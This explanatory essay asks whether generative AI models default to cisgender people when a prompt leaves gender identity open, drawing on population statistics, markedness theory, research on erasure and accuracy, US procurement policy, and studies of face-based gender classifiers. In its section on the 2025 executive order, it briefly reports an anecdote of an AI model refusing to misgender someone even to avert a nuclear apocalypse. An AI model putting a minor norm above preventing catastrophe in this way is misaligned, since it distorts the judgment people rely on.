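# Cisgender as the unstated default in generative AI: what models produce when a prompt omits gender identity and when it names one

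## Background: unmarked words, gender identity and what a model fills in

A generative AI model is a program that produces text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. Most prompts are short. A prompt for "a woman at a corporate event" doesn't specify her age, height or clothes, or whether she is cisgender or transgender, but the model still produces a particular woman. A model's *default* is what it tends to produce for an attribute that the prompt leaves open. The default for gender identity appears to be cisgender.

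### The terms

*Gender identity, England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2023) defines gender identity as a person's own sense of their gender, whether male, female or another category such as non-binary. A *cisgender* person's gender identity matches the sex recorded at their birth, and a *transgender* (or trans) person's differs from it. A trans woman is a woman who was recorded as male at birth, and a trans man is a man who was recorded as female. *Non-binary* people have a gender identity that is not simply man or woman. Only some of them call themselves trans, which makes them difficult to count. *Canada is the first country to provide census data* (Statistics Canada, 2022) reports transgender and non-binary people as separate groups, while some American surveys count non-binary people only among respondents who have already said they are transgender.

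*Gender presentation* is how a person looks and dresses in gendered terms, and it may not match their gender identity. A cisgender woman may wear a suit and a crew cut, and a trans woman may look to a stranger like any other woman. Even good surveys blur the two. The main American health survey lets transgender respondents describe themselves as "gender nonconforming", a phrase that often refers to presentation. But when interviewers have to explain the phrase, they define it as not identifying only as a man or only as a woman, so analysts treat it as an identity. The difference matters for pictures, which show presentation but not identity. It also matters for *misgendering* (referring to someone by a gender or pronoun that is not theirs), which often starts from a guess based on looks.

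### How many people are trans or non-binary

An attribute's *base rate* is the share of a population that has it. The base rate for trans and non-binary people is low everywhere anyone has measured it, but estimates vary several-fold, mostly because the questions differ.

The fullest recent American estimate of the transgender population comes from Herman and Flores's *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (2025), a report of the Williams Institute at the UCLA School of Law. It pooled about 800,000 answers to the question "Do you consider yourself to be transgender?", gathered from adults in 41 states between 2021 and 2023, and used modelling to produce estimates for the states that had not asked it. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* used telephone interviews and offered "transgender" as one answer among several. Pew Research Center's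 *The Experiences, Challenges and Hopes of Transgender and Nonbinary U.S. Adults* counted non-binary people whether or not they call themselves trans.

The highest and newest figure, reported by the news site Erin in the Morning, is the share of adults who are transgender or "gender-expansive" in an August 2026 analysis by the HRC Foundation, the research arm of an LGBTQ+ advocacy group. The foundation analysed about 2.45 million responses to an online Census Bureau survey. The survey recorded sex at birth and current gender separately, so it may include people who would answer no to the question Herman and Flores relied on. The foundation also suggests that people disclose more on a screen than to an interviewer.

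Census figures are lower. The Office for National Statistics (2025) has published its own result and Scotland's. The Australian Bureau of Statistics gives Australia's estimate alongside New Zealand's census figure in *ABS releases first ever estimates of LGBTI+ Australians*.

| Population | Share | Whom the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 0.8% | People who consider themselves transgender | Herman and Flores |
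| US adults | about 1.1% | 12% of the 9% who identify as LGBTQ+ | Gallup |
| US adults | 1.6% | Transgender or non-binary | Pew Research Center |
| US adults | 2.34% | Transgender or gender-expansive | HRC Foundation, as given by Erin in the Morning |
| England and Wales, 16 and over | 0.54% | Gender different from sex registered at birth | Office for National Statistics |
| Scotland, 16 and over | 0.44% | Trans, or with a trans history | Office for National Statistics |
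| Canada, 15 and over | 0.33% | Transgender (0.19%) plus non-binary (0.14%) | Statistics Canada |
| Australia | about 0.9% | Trans and gender diverse | Australian Bureau of Statistics |
| New Zealand | about 0.6% | Trans and gender diverse | Australian Bureau of Statistics |

None of these figures is precise. The 95% confidence interval around Herman and Flores's 0.8% runs from 0.73% to 1.64%, so their data are more compatible with a true share twice as high than with one half as high. In England and Wales, the problem is the question, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered ..." Of the people who answered no, 45% left the identity box blank, and another 23% wrote an identity that matched the sex they had given elsewhere on the form. Some of these people are trans, but others probably misread the question, especially those with weaker English. Because the group is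 so small, if three in every thousand cisgender respondents answered no by mistake, they would account for more than half of the published figure. The statisticians still regard about 1 in 200 as a fair indication of size, partly because Scotland's form, which explained the word "trans", produced a similar figure. They advise against using the English and Welsh figures for trans men, trans women and non-binary people separately.

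The share of people who identify as transgender varies more by age than by country. Herman and Flores estimate it at 3.3% for Americans aged 13 to 17, 2.7% for those aged 18 to 24 and 0.3% for those over 65. The share is therefore much higher for "a student" than for "a pensioner", even though neither prompt mentions gender identity.

Better data on gender identity is expected in some countries but not in others. Equality Australia (2025), a campaign group, expects gender identity results from Australia's 2026 census in June 2027. In the United States, 338 federal data collections dropped their gender identity measures in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to a Williams Institute count cited by the HRC Foundation.

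Comparing a model's output with the population requires one of these figures as a denominator. The *representation ratio* is a group's share of a model's output divided by its share of the population, so 1 means proportional. If one in 400 images for the prompt "a person" showed someone recognisably transgender, the ratio would be 0.31 against a base rate of 0.8% and 0.11 against 2.34%. Small samples can also mislead, because at a base rate of 0.8%, a proportional generator would produce no transgender people in about 45% of batches of 100 images.

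### Marked and unmarked words

Linguists use the term *markedness* to describe how the usual case goes unnamed while the unusual case gets a modifier. Gillespie uses weddings as an example in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility* (2024). People speak of a "gay wedding" but hardly ever of a "straight wedding", and "wedding" on its own brings to mind a bride and a groom. "Male nurse" and "oat milk" follow the same pattern.

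The idea began with speech sounds. Around 1930 Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson, two linguists of the Prague school, observed that in a pair of sounds, one is often the plain form and the other is the same form with something added. Jakobson extended this to grammar and meaning. "Lioness" adds a suffix to "lion" and refers only to females, while "lion" can mean either the male or the whole species.

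"Woman" covers every woman, trans women included, but in everyday use it also brings to mind a cisgender woman. This double use causes difficulty with prompts. A trans woman in the output would satisfy a request for "a woman", yet most users would be surprised if every woman they got was trans. The assumption that people are cisgender unless stated otherwise is called *cisnormativity*. The word "cisgender" marks the usual case, much as "acoustic guitar" became useful once there were electric ones. It is still uncommon outside writing about gender, so the caption on a wedding photograph would normally say "bride" rather than "cisgender bride".

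Sociologists borrowed the distinction from linguistics. Brekhus (1998), in *Sociology of the unmarked*, complained that his colleagues gave disproportionate attention to the marked, although the unmarked makes up the vast majority of social life. The writer Julia Serano, in *Prejudice and the Unmarked/Marked Mindset*, goes much further, treating the habit of marking as a cognitive bias that appears to underlie most forms of prejudice. Her claim is about human psychology, and readers can doubt it while accepting everything the linguists say about "lion" and "wedding".

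Software can show the same pattern. Gillespie recalls Safiya Noble's finding that a Google search for "professional hairstyles" returned only pictures of white people, and users had to add "Black" to see Black hairstyles. He counts such results as *representational harm*, which comes from how a group is depicted or left out rather than from denying it jobs, loans or other resources. Unlike a search engine, which can only return existing pictures, a generative model composes new ones.

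### From prompt to output

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Because the program draws at each step, the same prompt can give different answers. Gillespie ran each prompt fifty times on each tool, reasoning that a single answer reveals little about what the tool usually does.

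Suppose a prompt asks for a story about a woman who moves to a new town. The model soon gives her a name and a pronoun, then perhaps a mother, a school, an old photograph and a husband. It can add all of these without addressing whether she is cisgender. But if it happens to make her pregnant in the fourth paragraph, the story has established that she is not a trans woman. If nothing in the story indicates either way, most readers will assume she is cisgender.

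Most text-to-image models use diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it in stages. In training, developers add noise to captioned pictures and adjust a neural network until it can estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, a text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The program then fills a blank frame with noise, the network estimates the noise to remove, guided by the encoded prompt, and the program subtracts some of that estimate. Repeating this a few dozen times produces a picture. A different starting pattern of noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, runs this process on a compressed version of the image and expands it at the end. Some image models work more like language models and predict a picture as a sequence of visual tokens.

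A caption can say "a woman" without describing her, but a picture of a woman has to show a particular jaw, hairline and height. Where the prompt doesn't specify these features, the model fills them in from regularities in its training images. The picture shows only the woman's gender presentation, so any conclusion about whether she is cisgender comes from the viewer.

Many products use *prompt rewriting*, in which the system automatically edits the user's prompt before the image model acts on it, for instance by expanding "a woman" into a sentence about a woman in her thirties with dark curly hair. A default in such a product may come from the rewriting rather than the image model.

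### Four ways to ask for a woman

Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, were the first to study systematically how image models handle a range of gender identities, and their way of sorting prompts is useful beyond their own experiment. They wrote ten templates, five of them bare phrases such as "A … person" and five resembling commercial requests, such as "… person at a corporate event". They filled the gap with one of ten identity words or left it empty. Combining these with the possible nouns and pronouns produced 231 prompts.

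A prompt that omits gender identity, such as "a woman", is an *unmarked prompt*. Ungless and colleagues call this case the implicit norm. They write that the model will "assume" a cisgender person, and explain the scare quotes by saying that nearly everyone in the training data whose trans status goes unmentioned is cisgender. They take this as a premise based on the social norm, and it is a very plausible one.

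"A cisgender woman" states the norm explicitly. Hardly anyone would type it to request a picture, but it is useful as a control. "A transgender woman" differs from "a woman" both in the identity it names and in having a modifier, and a rather clinical one. "A cisgender woman" also has a modifier, but it keeps the identity that the unmarked prompt would be expected to produce. If a model treats "a woman" and "a cisgender woman" alike, any change with "a transgender woman" is due to the identity. Otherwise, some of the change may come merely from mentioning gender identity. The control is imperfect because models split unfamiliar words into fragments, and Ungless and colleagues suspected that the fragment "gender" in "cisgender" had its own effects.

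In "a transgender woman", the word "transgender" specifies a non-cisgender identity. It is an *explicit identity term*, a word in the prompt that directly specifies gender identity, as are "cisgender" and "non-binary". Ungless and colleagues deliberately use the label "non-cisgender" broadly. It covers trans, non-binary and agender people, Two-Spirit people (an identity specific to some Indigenous peoples of North America) and the term "latinx", which many readers will take as a word about ethnicity. The researchers acknowledge that several of these words have more than one meaning. An average over the whole category is therefore hard to interpret, and the results for single terms are more informative.

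Their scheme has no separate category for "a woman who transitioned in her twenties". This prompt contains no identity term, but a human reader knows the woman is trans from an *implicit cue*, a detail that suggests gender identity without naming it. A gender transition is close to conclusive and the pronoun "xyr" is a strong hint, but "they" is a weak one because English speakers also use it for anyone whose gender they don't know. One of the study's own templates has a pronoun slot, which produces implicit cues such as "Portrait of a smiling person stroking xyr dog lying on couch".

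Cues are harder for a model to interpret than identity terms. The word "transgender" appears in captions and articles about transgender people, so a model can learn the association directly. A cue such as "transitioned" also appears in sentences about people who moved from teaching into management. In the running example, it appears next to "woman" and "her", which by themselves steer a model towards the cisgender default.

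A correct response is also harder to define. A woman who transitioned in her twenties and is now fifty may look like any other woman of fifty. If an image model returns the same sort of picture for her as for "a woman", it may have drawn her accurately or ignored half the prompt, and a viewer cannot tell which from the picture. Text is easier to check. If a story begins with her transition and later has her giving birth, the model has not applied the cue consistently.

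## Whether a cisgender default erases people or reports the world accurately

Suppose a model given the prompt "a woman" almost always produces someone readers take to be cisgender. Some critics think this harms trans and non-binary people. Others think it is the right result because nearly all women are cisgender, and that changing it would introduce a bias rather than remove one. Little of the argument so far is specifically about gender identity. Most of it comes from disputes over sexuality, race and the balance of men and women, and some of those arguments apply to trans people better than others.

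### The case that the default erases

Gillespie approaches generative AI through the study of television. Minority groups were almost entirely absent from early television, an absence that media scholars in the 1970s called "symbolic annihilation". Advocates then spent decades winning more and better roles for them. Gillespie worries that a widely used writing tool could bring back the old imbalance by producing love stories and biographies that leave out the same people. Two of the five prompts he gave chatbots in 2023 asked for stories about couples. The others dealt with discrimination at work, a dispute between a white man and a Black man, and a bullied teenager. He intends his reasoning to apply to any group that tends to be left out when a prompt doesn't name it.

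He argues that visibility matters to two audiences. Members of a minority look for people like themselves, and finding some can help them work out who they are. Visibility also matters to everyone else, including people who are indifferent or hostile, because it publicly affirms that the group belongs in society. A trans teenager may look for a trans character, but her uncle, who won't, will meet one only in a story he wanted for some other reason.

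Defaults matter because people tend to keep them, even when they know how to change them. A story about a cisgender woman satisfies a request for "a woman" well enough that the user has no reason to try again. The assumption is also so familiar that the user may not realise there was a choice.

Gillespie's last point is that chatbot stories are harder to inspect than television. Anyone can watch a season of television and count the trans characters, and the advocacy group GLAAD publishes regular reports on LGBTQ characters. Each chatbot story, however, reaches only one user. If 200 people ask for a love story and 199 get a straight couple, none of the 199 would notice anything unusual, and the remaining user cannot tell whether the gay couple resulted from a policy, a mistake or chance.

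In *AI is making the world straighter*, written for the magazine *Gay Times*, Ball (2026) had to reconstruct such a pattern by hand. He reports asking ChatGPT ten times for a photograph of a happy couple kissing on holiday, wiping its memory between requests. All ten couples looked straight, and in every picture the man stood on the left and held the camera. The sample is small, and it is evidence about apparent sexuality, not trans status. The repeated position of the man and camera still supports Gillespie, because nobody could have noticed the repetition from a single picture.

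Erasure is one of five representational harms that Gillespie takes from earlier research. The others are stereotyping a group, demeaning it, treating it as a fixed natural category and denying people the chance to identify themselves. Erasure is harder to demonstrate than an insult because the evidence is usually an absence. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) note that a model may never depict a group, or may depict its members with the features of a dominant group, so that whatever is distinctive about them disappears. They call only the second "erasure". A thousand stories about women with no trans woman among them would be an example of omission. A story that mentions a woman's transition and then gives her a girlhood and a pregnancy like any cisgender woman's would be erasure in their sense.

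Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) say researchers have used the word "erasure" loosely. Their paper, *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language), argues that anyone who alleges erasure should specify six things. Their worked example is a news summary that obscures the role of the police in a fatal shooting. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to a cisgender default.

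| Component | Meaning | For stories about "a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what goes missing | Trans women |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | A large set of stories from one model |
| Background conditions | A social or historical pattern that it would be wrong to repeat | The long absence of trans people from popular media |
| Base knowledge | What the output ought to reflect | Disputed: the population, existing fiction, or only the prompt |
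| Alternative | A better output that repeats the pattern less | Disputed: about one trans woman in 100, or more than that |
| De-emphasis | How the actual output differs from the better one | Trans women appear only when a prompt names them |

The two camps disagree mostly over the row on base knowledge. Liu and colleagues point out that a summary can hardly erase someone's nationality if the original article never mentioned it. Someone who thinks a story should reflect only its prompt can likewise argue that a prompt about "a woman" mentions no trans women, so the model left none out. Critics of the cisgender default have to argue that a story should draw on more than the words of the request, which is plausible because the model has to invent nearly everything in the story.

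### The case that the default is accurate

About 99 adults in 100 are cisgender, give or take a percentage point depending on the survey. Defenders of the default say that a model that produces cisgender people when asked for people is describing the world, and that this no more insults trans people than a picture of a right-handed tennis player insults left-handers. They add that a tool should do what its user asks, and that inserting a trait the user never mentioned puts the developer's purposes ahead of the user's. In their view, a user who wants a trans character can get one by adding a word to the prompt.

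Hardly any scholars defend a cisgender default outright, but several defend parts of this position. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), which proposes a way to make generated images more varied, gives transgender and cisgender people as an example where equal shares "may not reflect societal realities or goals", even though equal rights remain the aim. It also criticizes research on bias for often neglecting this point. The argument is directed at a fifty-fifty split, which few people want, but the same reasoning makes base rates relevant to choosing any other proportion.

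Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, propose real proportions as a possible benchmark. They argue that developers who depart from it should explicitly justify the departure so that users can see which values shaped the system. They worry that a model could otherwise nudge people away from their own standards without their noticing. The benchmark's support comes mostly from a survey of Americans, who broadly wanted pictures to match what they believed the real proportions to be. The survey covered only men and women, and Richter and colleagues leave open whether the preference is ethically right.

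*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that instructions to diversify the people in historical scenes made the pictures more varied but less faithful to who had taken part. This is a strong objection to adding diversity where a historical record exists, but a much weaker one for "a woman at a corporate event", because there is no real woman to misrepresent. Google drew a similar distinction after its Gemini model, in 2024, produced images of racially varied German soldiers of the Second World War. It wrote that a user who asks for football players may well want a range of people, while a user who specifies a type of person or a historical setting should get exactly that.

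### The 2025 executive order

The United States government has turned a related view into purchasing policy. In his executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, President Trump describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI. He defines DEI to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the incorporation of listed concepts including "transgenderism". Many trans people reject that word because it makes being trans sound like a doctrine, and the order groups it with doctrines and theories such as critical race theory.

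The order's only other passage on gender identity is an anecdote about an AI model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order doesn't use the word "cisgender" or address the gender identity of characters that a model invents. Trump's example of manipulated representation is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers.

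The binding part is narrower than the preamble. It lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers when a user wants factual information or analysis, so it hardly applies to a request for a short story. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

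Under the neutrality principle, a developer that trains a model so that about one woman in 100 in its stories is trans would have to consider whether officials might call that an ideological judgment, though the order does let vendors meet the transparency requirement through disclosure, for instance by publishing the standing instructions that the model receives. A developer that does nothing faces no such difficulty, even if its model never produces a trans woman unless a user asks, because nobody intended the result. In effect the order treats whatever emerges from the training data as the neutral starting point, and Gillespie argues that it isn't neutral.

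The order was still in force in late 2026. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Agencies may also ask vendors for bias test results. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and never mentions gender identity. It extends to image generators only "where practicable", and it expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

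The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own mandatory purchasing rules in May. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October the Pentagon told its acquisition staff that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language. But the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, had by then softened its own contract clause. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the agency dropped the ban on ideological judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles", and asked contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. It kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The officials running the test would presumably decide whether an unrequested trans character counts as such content.

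All of this applies to what the government buys. Trump writes in the order that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market, so a company with no federal customers can set its defaults as it likes.

### The "just ask" argument

Much of the case for the cisgender default depends on the claim that anyone who wants a trans character can ask for one. If that is right, the default does no harm and can stay.

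1. When a prompt leaves gender identity open, the model has to settle on something, and most users are content with the commonest answer.
2. A user who wants a trans character can get one by adding a word.
3. Changing the default would give some users a trait that they did not request.
4. The default therefore deprives nobody of what they want, while changing it would impose something on people who don't want it.

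Gillespie raises this objection himself. He grants the second step for the case he tested, because whenever he asked for a story about two men falling in love, he got one. But he replies that precise prompting solves only half the problem, since it serves people who want to see themselves represented and does nothing for the much larger number who would never ask. He compares relying on it to suggesting that one cable channel with Black characters removes the need for them on any other.

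He also finds a weakness in the third step. Users who get an unexpected gay couple may protest that they "didn't ask" for one, but they didn't ask for a straight couple either. Likewise, when a prompt says "a woman", the model adds a detail the prompt left open whether it makes her trans or cisgender, and users notice only the marked addition.

This is a good reply, but television reaches a mass audience, while a bedtime story that a father generates for his daughter reaches only the two of them. The story may slightly affect her idea of who belongs in society, but nobody else's. The comparison with cable channels therefore works best when people publish what a model writes, or when so many people read such stories in private that the total effect resembles broadcasting. Gillespie accepts that his concerns may matter less if people treat the output as a rough draft, although he also thinks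 the assumptions could then become harder to spot. He tested the tools without studying users, so he has no direct evidence of an effect on anybody's attitudes.

A deeper difficulty is that the reply justifies changing the default by its effect on people who didn't ask for the change. That is close to what Trump's order calls a social agenda. Someone could agree that meeting more trans characters would make hostile readers friendlier and still object to a company pursuing that goal through a tool they are using to write a birthday speech. Gillespie shares some of this unease, but he thinks the more profound problem is that a few design teams at a few companies set the proportions at all. Those teams would still be setting the proportions if they left the default alone.

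He also does not say what share of love stories should feature LGBTQ people. He asks whether it should match their share of the population, and if so whether to use the American or the global figure, and concludes that no answer is right or even widely agreed on. Developers who accept his argument would know that almost none is too few, but they would still not know what share to aim for.

Finally, his concession about the second step covers gay couples. A story about two men in love needs only two men's names and the right pronouns, but a story about a trans woman also needs the right amount of attention to her being trans. If a request for a trans woman returns a caricature, or a story about nothing except her transition, users cannot really get what they want by asking, and the argument fails by its own standard.

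### What a 1% base rate implies

Part of the accuracy argument is numerical and can be checked. If 1% of people are trans, a model that mirrors the population makes about one character in 100 trans. That base rate justifies output that is overwhelmingly cisgender, but not output that is entirely cisgender, which would have a representation ratio of zero.

When a model invents a woman, there is no fact about whether she is trans for the story to get right or wrong. Only a collection of stories can match the population or fail to. With a real woman you knew nothing about, always guessing that she isn't trans would be right 99% of the time, while randomly guessing that she is once in every 100 tries would be right 98.02% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01). The most common answer is the best single guess about a real person, so it is easy to see why people treat "nearly all" as "all".

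Counting is complicated by the fact that a character can be trans without the text mentioning it. A trans woman who meets her husband at a pottery class might well get through a three-paragraph love story without the subject coming up. Let *b* be the base rate and *d* the share of trans characters whom the text identifies as trans. The expected share of identifiable trans characters is then *b* × *d*, and the chance of finding none among *n* independently drawn characters is (1 − *bd*)^*n*. With a base rate of 1%, a perfectly proportional model would give these results:

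| Trans characters whom the text identifies | Expected rate | Chance of none in 200 characters | Characters needed before none is surprising (under 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 100 | 13% | About 300 |
| Half | 1 in 200 | 37% | About 600 |
| One in ten | 1 in 1,000 | 82% | About 3,000 |

Nobody knows the right value of *d*, and it surely varies by genre. None of the roughly 200 love stories that Gillespie collected from one prompt, with two characters each, identifies a character as trans. A proportional model would have about a 2% chance of producing that result if it identified every trans character, and about a 67% chance if it identified one in ten. Small tests therefore cannot show much about whether models omit trans characters.

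Gillespie acknowledges that his characters are open to other readings. In a story about Alex the software engineer and Lena the graphic designer, for example, a reader could take Lena to be a trans woman. He gives this ambiguity little weight because very few readers will take her that way, so it does "no real political work."

If defenders of the default count characters with no stated gender identity as cisgender, the output is close to 100% cisgender and doesn't match the population. If they treat those characters' gender identity as open, the stories exclude nobody, but they also contain no information about gender identity, so they can't be accurate about it. Critics have to accept that if Lena's gender identity is open, the erasure depends on the assumptions readers bring from every other story they know. A developer could counter those assumptions only by making some characters explicitly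 trans, including in stories where it has no bearing on the plot.

That remedy risks overemphasizing people's differences. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, whose work Engelmann and Susser build on, argues that social norms can deny people equal standing by ignoring what is distinctive about them or by attributing too much difference to them. A character who announces that she is trans while ordering coffee may be an example of the second problem.

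The choice of population also matters, because the share of people who are trans varies so much by age. Liu and colleagues raise a more basic question about a study of how often language models name different countries. The study used each country's share of the world's English speakers as its benchmark, and they ask why a model's probabilities should match that distribution rather than, for example, the countries where its users come from. Anyone who calls a cisgender default accurate has to answer the same question first. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes an image system that lets users choose equal shares, real-world statistics or a goal of their own. This makes the choice visible but doesn't settle which option is best.

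Evidence on race gives some reason to doubt that a model's defaults match the population. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared recent image models with the US census, using prompts that hint at race through a surname, a job or a place. Results for software developers were fairly accurate, but Google's Imagen-4 Fast underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that most image models rarely insert people who don't belong in a scene, but show too little variety where it would be expected. If models underrepresent a group that makes up more than 5% of the relevant population, they could easily leave out one that makes up 1%. However, this is an inference from race to gender identity, and only direct measurement can confirm it.

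Engelmann and Susser argue that an output should be judged by whether it helps or hinders people in taking part in society as equals, so even perfect statistical accuracy would not be enough for them. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches returned mostly men for doctors and mostly women for nurses. Those results were more or less accurate at the time, but arguably still reinforced women's lower status. By the same standard, a model that made exactly one character in 100 trans could still fail if all of those characters were murder victims.

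Engelmann and Susser admit that deliberately departing from reality could make a system less reliable and reduce its users' trust, and they want the public, not engineers, to weigh this. Opponents can fairly object that the standard gives developers nothing to measure. The standard is also demanding for critics of the cisgender default. Engelmann and Susser hold that inaccuracy alone doesn't prove injustice, so these critics would need to show that the absence of trans characters lowers trans people's standing.

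### Facts that would change the argument

Measurement cannot settle whether invented people should mirror real ones, or whether a company may try to change its users' attitudes, but much of the rest of the dispute is factual. The most obvious thing to measure is how often prompts that omit gender identity produce a recognisably trans character. A rate near one in 100 would largely answer the complaint about omission, while a rate of zero across several thousand characters would be hard to defend as accurate. The "just ask" argument depends on what a model produces when a prompt names an identity, and on whether users who would welcome a trans character think to ask for one.

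Both sides also rely on assumptions about readers. If most people take an unmarked character to be cisgender, as Gillespie expects, the output excludes trans people in practice, even when the text leaves the character's gender identity open. Whether that exclusion affects how people regard their trans neighbours is a separate question, and an analogy with television cannot settle it for stories that one person reads once. Counting trans people in pictures is difficult because it isn't clear that anyone can tell by looking whether a person is trans.

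## The view that gender identity cannot be seen in a picture

Several researchers argue that people can't tell by looking at a picture whether it includes a trans person. A portrait of a woman at a corporate event shows her hair, jaw and jacket, but not her gender identity or the sex recorded at her birth. Critics and defenders of the cisgender default both assume that people can make this judgment from a model's output, which is often true of stories.

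If gender identity cannot be seen in a picture, part of the cisgender default comes from viewers, who assume that a woman in a generated image is cisgender. This also creates a problem for anyone who wants image models to show more trans people, because viewers would not notice the addition of trans women who look like other women. To make them noticeable, a model would have to add a visible sign, such as a heavy jaw or a trans pride flag, and a model that always did so would be relying on a stereotype.

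A researcher could in principle ask the person in a photograph about their gender identity. But the "fictive humans" in generated pictures have no inherent gender or ethnicity, as Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stable Bias*. If a generated portrait of a woman has no accompanying text, researchers can only ask whether viewers would take her to be cisgender.

### Software that guesses gender from faces

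Much of this argument comes from a dispute over automatic gender recognition, software that classifies people in photographs or video as male or female. Its developers have proposed using it to choose advertisements for passers-by and to control access to toilets. On International Women's Day in 2019, some Berlin ticket machines used it to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*.

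In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition for three assumptions: that there are only two genders, that a person's gender never changes, and that the body reveals it. About 95% of the papers relied on the first, 72% on the second and 60% on the third. Among papers mainly about gender, 82% relied on the third. Most of the remaining papers never discussed these assumptions, rather than rejecting them. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a photograph labelled female was of "a man in a wig", apparently without considering that the person might be trans.

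Keyes also considers whether developers could fix the technology by training it on trans people's faces, as some had tried to do. Keyes objects that trans people's own knowledge of their gender takes priority over what others assigned to them, so a trans-inclusive system for assigning gender without consent is "a contradiction in terms". This objection would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

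In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs and ran them through commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. Each photograph showed one clear face, and there were 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender.

| Hashtag | Average share classified correctly | Range across the four services |
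|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% to 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% to 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% to 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% to 76.0% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | The services offered only "male" and "female" or equivalents |

The zero follows from the design of the services, so the researchers didn't need to measure it. They also warn that the #woman photographs may include trans women, since many call themselves women. The comparison is therefore between people who mention being trans and people who don't. The gap is still large. Such systems can also misclassify men. University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that two systems disagreed about the gender of the lead author, Scheuerman, who is a man.

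These results are usually cited, rightly, as evidence that the services treat trans people worse. But the services also correctly put 87% of the trans women in the same category as other women, and nothing in that output would show that they were trans.

The mistakes can't be used to identify trans women either. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women are trans, the services make errors at the rates in the table, and the #woman rate applies to cisgender women. The services would label about 168 cisgender women and 13 trans women as male, so about 93% of the mislabeled women would be cisgender. If the prompt "a woman" produces a figure that software labels male, the label is poor evidence that the model has depicted a trans woman.

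### Why a gender guess can be wrong to make and still useful

Researchers who study bias in image models nevertheless routinely sort faces by gender. To show that a model usually depicts engineers as men, someone has to decide which pictures show men. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) try to explain how such guesses can be objectionable and still reveal real discrimination. They separate whether a prediction is legitimate from whether a measurement based on it is valid.

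Legitimacy concerns whether a prediction should have any authority over people. Dong and Wang call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they conclude that every gender prediction does this to some degree. Even a correct guess implies that an outsider can tell someone's gender from their face, reinforces the association between certain looks and certain genders, and sorts people into a fixed set of labels. People make the same guesses, but others can correct them in conversation, whereas a program's categories stay the same until its developer changes them.

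Validity concerns whether a measurement supports the conclusions drawn from it. It depends on what the researcher wants to know, as Dong and Wang illustrate with four ways of studying discrimination in employment:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | Asking people their gender to study pay gaps | Asking people their gender to study bias among online recruiters |
| **Illegitimate** | Guessing gender from online photographs to study bias among online recruiters | Guessing gender from online photographs to study pay gaps |

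A recruiter looking at a photograph reacts to the gender they perceive, so perceived gender is the right thing to measure, even if it differs from the applicant's gender identity. The pay examples are less clear-cut, since employers who set wages also act on what they perceive. Still, a guess based on appearance can be good evidence about discrimination that depends on appearance.

Dong and Wang then borrow a distinction from Julia Serano, who treats marking as a source of prejudice. *Traditional sexism* favours men and masculinity over women and femininity. *Oppositional sexism* targets people who depart from gender norms, and includes transphobia and homophobia. A trans woman may face both at once.

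Traditional sexism often works through perception. A man who harasses women in the street treats a non-binary person the same way if he takes them for a woman. Software that estimates perceived gender can therefore help to measure bias against women. But much of the harm to trans and non-binary people consists of ignoring or denying their identity, and software that has no information about identity can't measure that. Sorting people by appearance also contributes to the harm.

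Dong and Wang allow a partial exception, because people who look gender-nonconforming can face hostility whether they are trans or cisgender, and a system that recognised visible signs of nonconformity might measure some of it. Dong and Wang still want researchers to develop other ways to measure oppositional sexism. They would accept guessed gender only for describing patterns across many people, and only when it brings a benefit that no reasonable alternative could.

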